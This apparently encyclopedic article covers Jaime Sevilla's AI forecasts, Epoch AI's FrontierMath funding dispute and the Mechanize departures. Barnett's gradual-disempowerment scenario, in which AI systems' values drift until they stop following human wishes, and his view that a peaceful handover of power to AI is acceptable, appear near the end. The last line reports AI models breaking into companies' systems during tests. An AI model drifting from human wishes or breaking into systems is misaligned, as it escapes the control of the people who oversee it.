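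Yafah Edelman, Epoch's head of data and analysis, still thought the investment side was GATE's biggest flaw when discussing it with Sevilla on Epoch AI's podcast in September 2025. (The transcript seldom names the speakers, but the context usually identifies them.) Edelman thought real investors look at what AI earns now and invest some multiple of it, perhaps ten times, rather than weighing up every possible future and betting accordingly. Edelman also guessed that each further tenfold expansion of infrastructure would take a year longer than the last. Sevilla agreed that this kind of investor reluctance was hard to model and thought it helped explain why Epoch's economic projections had been "so aggressive".

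### Sevilla's own forecasts

In the interview that Filan published in October 2024, Sevilla was asked when AI would be able to take over scientific and technological progress from people, and he answered with an amount of compute instead of a year. He said models trained with about 10²⁶ FLOP clearly could not do it. At the other extreme, Ajeya Cotra had estimated that re-running the evolution of the human species would take about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and he thought developers could do better than evolution. He spread his own estimate roughly evenly across the factors of ten between 10²⁶ and 10³⁶ FLOP.

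Sevilla expected the largest run to reach about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Taken literally, this forecast and his range for the compute needed imply about a 30% chance that 2030's compute would be enough, since 10²⁹ is three-tenths of the way through the range. He did not draw that conclusion, and he warned Filan not to take such numbers very seriously.

In January 2025, on the first episode of Epoch AI's *Epoch After Hours*, Sevilla repeated the forecast of 10,000 times GPT-4's compute by the end of the decade. He was "pretty confident" that developers could reach that scale if they were willing to pay, and he estimated that it would require 5 to 15 gigawatts of power.

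His colleagues disagreed widely about what would follow. In March 2025 Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had among the longest and shortest timelines at Epoch, compared their views on Epoch AI's podcast. They estimated when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away and Barnett's was 10 to 15. Erdil thought AI was improving much faster at mathematics and programming than at long, ordinary tasks, and that most of the economy depends on those tasks. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu soon left to start a company, and told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was about three decades away.

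Sevilla's most detailed forecast is from the September 2025 conversation with Edelman, *Forecasting AI progress until 2040*. They described what they considered the most likely course of events if current trends continued:

- **By 2030**, the largest training run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP, which they called a thousand times current runs. AI companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year.
- **By about 2035**, AI can do every cognitive task as cheaply as a person, and economic growth reaches 10% a year. Sevilla's modal date for such AI, meaning the single most likely one, was 2034; Edelman's usual answer was 2035.
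- **By about 2038**, hundreds of millions of robots or more are at work. After 2040 the two no longer trusted their methods.

Sevilla's median date, the date by which he gave such AI even odds of arriving, was later than 2034, "potentially a decade later". He could think of more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Quoting 2034 as the year by which he expects such AI therefore overstates his confidence.

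Sevilla expected robots to be the next bottleneck, because only about 30% of working time in the United States goes on tasks that people could do remotely. Edelman was less sure, arguing that AI might make robots much cheaper and that a bigger question was how much would change once AI became far more intelligent than people. Even at $100,000 each, $100 billion would buy only a million robots. One of them compared the task to the car industry and put world production at 100,000 cars a year, but it is actually around 90 million. Industry can therefore build large machines in such numbers, though carmakers took many decades to reach that level.

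### Do the numbers fit together?

A thousandfold increase in five years requires almost exactly fourfold growth a year. In the same conversation, Edelman expected growth to slow because much of the past increase had come from longer training runs. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow by a factor of only 2.5 to 3 a year, or about 100 to 240 over five years. Epoch AI estimates that training runs will reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Data centres also take longer to build as they get bigger. xAI finished its Colossus site in 122 days, but Epoch AI expects Meta's much larger Hyperion to take four to five years.

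The forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP could still be correct even if this objection rules out "a thousandfold". Epoch estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run at the time, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁹ would take a 200-fold increase, for which growth of 2.9 times a year would be enough.

The date of 2034 is harder to defend. Sevilla guessed that the last cognitive tasks would need about 100 times more compute than the largest run of 2030, and that developers would have it by 2034. This would require compute to grow more than threefold a year in a period when he expected slower growth. By Edelman's rule, the first three tenfold expansions would take six years and the next two another nine, ending in 2040. The rule is about infrastructure, so better chips would shorten this somewhat, but the timeline still fits Sevilla's median better than his modal date.

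The growth forecast has a similar gap. Sevilla's rule of thumb was that automating 1% of all tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's economic growth. If, over a decade, AI took over the 30% of work that can be done remotely, growth would rise from 2% to about 5%. To reach 10%, AI would have to take over that work in less than four years, or speed up science enough to make up the difference.

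### What had happened by December 2026

AI has progressed faster in mathematics than Sevilla expected. His "bold prediction" was that by 2030 AI would do most of the work of solving one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with some guidance from mathematicians. This happened in about eight months. The Decoder (May 2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points in a plane. In November 2026, AI was also used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Edelman had said that an AI solution to it within five years would not be that surprising, while Sevilla had thought AI was more likely to solve some other problem.

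People who follow AI disagree about what this implies for the rest of the forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel cited mathematics as a major reason to expect AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030. Erdil argued in 2025 that automating mathematics would do little for the economy by itself. But Erdil's timeline has shortened too. In March 2025, Erdil thought AI that could do any remote job was about 30 years away. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Patel in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

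Revenue is also ahead of the forecast by Sevilla and Edelman, who thought it could double every year until 2030. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Fortune, November 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI's revenue almost tripled to $10 billion (The Next Web, November 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The two companies' combined revenue was more than five times that of a year before, and two more doublings would take it past $400 billion a year. However, growth shows signs of slowing. Fortune put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier (December 2026, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*).

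Sevilla expected AI to write most code by 2030, with engineers still reviewing it. Edelman doubted that the reviewing would last, because people would seldom find a mistake. AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but these are unusually early adopters, and AI still often fails without help. OpenAI (November 2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its agents completed unaided 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

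Jobs have changed more slowly. Sevilla and Edelman considered call centres an easy case for automation, and Edelman said it was already happening. Revelio Labs found that global call centre employment was just 5.3% below its December 2023 peak (*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, October 2026).

Sevilla's forecast for training compute now looks harder to meet than when he made it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times over the year to November 2026, close to Edelman's slower rate. Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September 2026, so the size of the largest run must now grow about 3.5 times a year to reach 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

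## Sevilla's statements on AI risk and the disputes over Epoch's independence

In 2024 Sevilla could not decide whether AI should develop faster or slower, but by April 2025 he favoured faster development. Between those dates Epoch went through two public disputes, one over OpenAI's funding of a mathematics benchmark and the other over colleagues who left to found an automation company.

### Undecided in 2024

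Near the end of the 2024 interview, Filan asked whether Epoch's research would help people build more capable AI, and whether listeners who feared a catastrophe from AI should worry about that. Sevilla said it would help to some extent, because people who understand AI better can build it better, but he thought companies already knew much of what Epoch published. He said the research might speed AI up but everyone would be better prepared for it, and he found it hard to say how the two effects compared.

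Filan pressed him on whether Epoch might understand AI trends better than the companies did, since the psychologist Philip Tetlock had found that people who work hard at forecasting can match intelligence analysts who see classified material. Sevilla thought this was partly true, because Epoch looks at the whole field while each company concentrates on its own details. If Epoch notices things that companies miss, its work may help them more than his earlier answer suggested.

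Sevilla was "just very confused" about the pace of AI. He thought going slowly would give society time to think, but going quickly might sooner produce AI that could help with alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend. He thought governments were handling the short-term risks fairly sensibly, but he found the risk of losing control of AI harder to assess. His opinion about long-term risk changed from day to day.

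### Who owned FrontierMath

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming its sponsor. On 20 December OpenAI presented its o3 model and reported that it had solved about 25% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch added a line to its paper that day thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the problems and solutions. OpenAI's access became public in January. The economist Paul Romer was among the critics, and in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* he accused OpenAI of paying Epoch secretly in return for privileged access. He also quoted Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, who acknowledged that Epoch had not yet verified the 25% score itself.

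Besiroglu and Sevilla set out the terms of Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI on 23 January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It also had the solutions, except those for a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finalising that set and would give OpenAI only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

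Epoch can use the holdout set to detect cheating, because a model that had learned the other 250 solutions should do much worse on the 50 it had not seen. Small advantages would be hard to detect. If a model can solve a quarter of such problems, its score on 50 of them has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. OpenAI could also, in principle, have asked its own mathematicians to solve the 50.

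The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch. But the contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying. Epoch later admitted that it had disclosed the funding only to contributors who explicitly asked. Critics argued that some of the others would have refused to take part had they known.

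Besiroglu said OpenAI had verbally promised not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI researchers denied using them to guide o3's development. The critics replied that a company can benefit from a test without training on it. If it has the answers, it can score many small experimental models and keep the design changes that raise the score. If Epoch alone had the answers and graded finished models, the company would learn much less from each score.

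Others thought the advantage was minor, since OpenAI could set aside some of its own training problems for the same purpose or pay mathematicians to write new ones. The likely cost supports this view. One outside estimate put the whole benchmark at $400,000 to $2 million, based on about 1,000 problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned. Even if OpenAI gained little, contributors had lost the chance to make an informed choice.

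Epoch called its handling of the disclosure a mistake, and Besiroglu said it should have negotiated harder. In January, Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. In June, it committed to owning its future benchmarks and giving AI companies fair access to them, for instance by publishing them or selling access to any company. These promises did not change the existing contracts. OpenAI had already commissioned a harder tier of FrontierMath and would again be the only AI company with access. Epoch acknowledged that the arrangement had reduced confidence in OpenAI's scores.

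The dispute also led people to ask what Epoch's leaders thought about AI risk. That January, Sevilla wrote that slowing AI down would be a mistake. He also wrote, "I personally take AI risks seriously", and said that getting evidence about them was still a large part of his motivation. In another comment, he said it wasn't his place to make such a decision for everyone.

### The departures to Mechanize

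In April 2025 Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil announced Mechanize, a company that aims to enable the automation of the entire economy as soon as possible. Its investors included Nat Friedman, who had paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. According to Epoch AI, four employees, including Besiroglu, left for the new company.

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces in which AI models practise tasks such as using a computer, coordinating with others and changing plans when something goes wrong. Each attempt is scored, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A benchmark also consists of tasks and a way to score them, so people who have built benchmarks already have many of the skills needed for this work. The founders estimate the potential market at $60 trillion a year, roughly what all the world's workers earn.

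Many people worried about AI had thought Epoch was on their side. In Fortune, Dyos (2025) described it as an AI governance institution in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. The newsletter writer thezvi called it an AI safety organisation in *You Better Mechanize*, which collected reactions to the launch. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, respected the founders' work at Epoch but expected automation on this scale to be a huge loss for most people. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, found it jarring that specialists in testing AI had used work done for the public good as a starting point for speeding up AI.

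Tao Lin, who had talked with the founders over several years, did not feel betrayed. Lin said they had discussed safety in good faith but had never seemed opposed to faster AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Epoch's people had clearly presented safety as a priority, and quoted Sevilla's January remark about taking risks seriously. That remark shows what Sevilla thought, but it is poor evidence of what the three founders thought, since their opinions differed from his.

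One such difference concerns gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence over society as AI takes over its functions, without a violent seizure of power. In 2023, Barnett had described how this might happen. In his scenario, AI's share of economic output rises from 10% to nearly all of it within about ten years. People stop working and leave the real decisions to AI systems, which at first serve them. The systems' values then drift until the systems no longer follow human wishes.

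Barnett called that outcome very bad at the time. In 2025, Kulveit quoted the passage in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* as a sign that Barnett's values had shifted. Barnett replied that the original wording had been poor. He said it would be wrong for AI systems to take power by force, but that if people handed it over peacefully, through law and trade, the result would probably be good or at least neutral. Kulveit, who had co-written a paper on gradual disempowerment, thought the founders were ignoring society's ability to coordinate and choose a different path. Unlike Barnett, Sevilla named gradual disempowerment as one of his two main worries about AI.

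How much harm Mechanize could do depends partly on when superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives. As thezvi pointed out, the founders did not expect it until about 2045. If they are right, automating ordinary jobs in the meantime mainly brings everyday benefits sooner, but if superintelligence is close, the same work leaves less time to prepare. Some defenders of the company also doubted that one start-up with a very ambitious goal would make any noticeable difference.

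Sevilla stayed at Epoch and said he would not join Mechanize. Epoch's account reposted the launch announcement and wished the founders luck, which some readers took as an endorsement. Habryka asked whether Mechanize would have to pay for using Epoch's benchmarks. In its June statement, Epoch gave only a general rule that it might negotiate a fair price when former staff wanted to make money from work they had done there.

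### Why Sevilla wanted AI sooner

During the argument over Mechanize, Sevilla stated his position more plainly than before, saying, "on net I support faster development of AI". He wanted people to benefit from it earlier. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he was worried about gradual disempowerment and the concentration of power. He said he had helped start Epoch to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more and events unfolded.

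His two remaining worries are not obvious reasons to want AI sooner. Kulveit had criticised Mechanize for wanting full automation as soon as possible without a sensible answer to gradual disempowerment, and the same criticism applies to anyone who fears gradual disempowerment and still wants AI sooner. Sevilla's position is consistent if delay would do little to reduce the dangers he worries about, or if the benefits of earlier AI outweigh them.

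He argued mainly from AI's benefits, and in personal terms. "I selfishly care about me, my friends and family benefitting from AI," he wrote. He thought it might matter a great deal for some of his older relatives whether explosive growth (by which he meant economic growth of at least 30% a year for several years) came in 10 years or 20.

In the same discussion, Sevilla posed a hypothetical in which waiting 100 years would reduce the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%. He said he would not wait, because nearly everyone he knows would probably be dead by then, but he would seriously consider it if waiting cut the risk by a factor of 100. He added that he did not think anyone was likely to face this choice. He did not present the 15% as his own estimate.

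Whether to wait depends on whose interests count. If a good future with AI would last 10,000 years and a bad outcome would destroy all of it, waiting a century gives up 1% of that future, while cutting the risk by 14 percentage points saves 14% of it on average. Someone who cares equally about all generations should therefore wait. But for most people alive today, waiting means dying before the benefits arrive, while going ahead gives them an 85% chance of a good outcome.

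It is harder to explain why a hundredfold reduction might change his mind. It would cut the risk from 15% to 0.15%, which is 14.85 percentage points instead of 14. Someone who thinks a 14-point cut is not worth a century has little reason to think a 14.85-point cut might be. Sevilla was writing informally, so his numbers are best read as a sign of how much he values the lives of people he knows.

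His critics objected first to the word "selfishly". Effective altruists generally try to give everyone's welfare equal weight, and some were disappointed that the head of a charity they had supported did not. Sevilla answered that he cared about the wider world too, but that most people care more about those they love and he resented having to pretend otherwise. He had turned down opportunities at major AI companies because he thought his work at Epoch did more good. Several effective altruists defended him and pointed out that few members of the movement are completely impartial in their own lives.

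A more careful version of the objection was that Sevilla should not give his relatives' interests extra weight in his work, just as a politician who loves their mother should not favor her when voting on a law. Critics argued that people who work on AI, like politicians, make decisions that could endanger others without their consent. Defenders replied that politicians often say they want a better world for their children, and nobody calls that a conflict of interest. They added that Epoch can't speed up AI for Sevilla's relatives alone, so any benefit to them would also reach everyone else of their generation.

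But age groups have different interests. A 70-year-old may reasonably accept more risk to get medical advances within ten years than a 20-year-old, who has more time to wait. If Sevilla thinks mostly of older relatives, he may accept more risk than younger people would want. That is a reason to question his judgement about how fast AI should advance, but it does not show that he misused his position.

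### What donors had paid for

Epoch's first large grant came from a programme on the risks of advanced AI, and in early 2023 Epoch asked effective altruists for enough money to last until September 2025. Some donors may therefore have given when Epoch's leaders seemed more worried about AI than they were when they spent the money. One critic asked whether Epoch should offer to return unspent donations, as a progressive campaign group perhaps should if it moved to the centre.

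The comparison only partly works. Donors to a campaign pay for it to take a side, whereas Epoch's donors paid for data and forecasts, which they received. Sevilla said he had tried to be open about his views, but he changed his mind often and explaining every change took a lot of time. Coefficient Giving, the charity's largest donor, does not seem to have been put off, since it made its large grant of October 2026 well after the Mechanize dispute. Smaller donors may have felt differently.

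### What Epoch's neutrality covers

Two months after the departures, Sevilla set out a policy for the whole organisation, stating that Epoch AI is "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI will benefit society. It will take on projects that speed AI up or slow it down, provided their main purpose is to improve public understanding. It takes no side on policy but may point out consequences, for example that legislators would have to keep raising a compute threshold if they wanted it to affect only a few developers.

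This rule covers a project's purpose but not its side effects. Suppose a new benchmark would teach the public a lot but also help companies improve their models. Under the rule, Epoch can go ahead without deciding whether the help to companies is good or bad. People who expect AI to cause a catastrophe would see that help as a serious harm, while enthusiasts would see it as an extra benefit, so both would regard ignoring it as a substantive choice.

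Sevilla keeps his opinions separate from Epoch's and says its staff disagree with one another. Their later careers support this. Marius Hobbhahn, another co-founder, left to start Apollo Research, which studies, among other things, whether AI models scheme against their users. Still, a chief executive influences whom an organisation hires and what it studies. Epoch describes its view of which questions matter most as "opinionated". Even if every figure in its database is accurate, Epoch could give little attention to a subject that worries its critics more than it worries Sevilla.

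Sevilla pointed to two well-known forecasts that rely heavily on Epoch's work, *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, as evidence that it is useful to people of all opinions. Both predict that AI will soon surpass people and warn of the dangers, and he disagrees with both. Their use of Epoch's figures suggests that the figures are not slanted towards his conclusions. It is weaker evidence about the assumptions he shares with those forecasters, above all that growth in computing power is a good guide to what AI will be able to do. A harder test would be whether researchers who reject that assumption also find Epoch's work useful.

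Because Sevilla has said that he would like AI to arrive sooner, readers can look for signs of that preference in Epoch's choice of topics and in how it presents uncertain results.

Sevilla's clearest statements on AI risk date from April 2025, and he says he often changes his mind. Epoch AI's list of his publications, which runs to May 2026, includes no title about AI risk. He has made no known comment on the 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' computer systems during tests.
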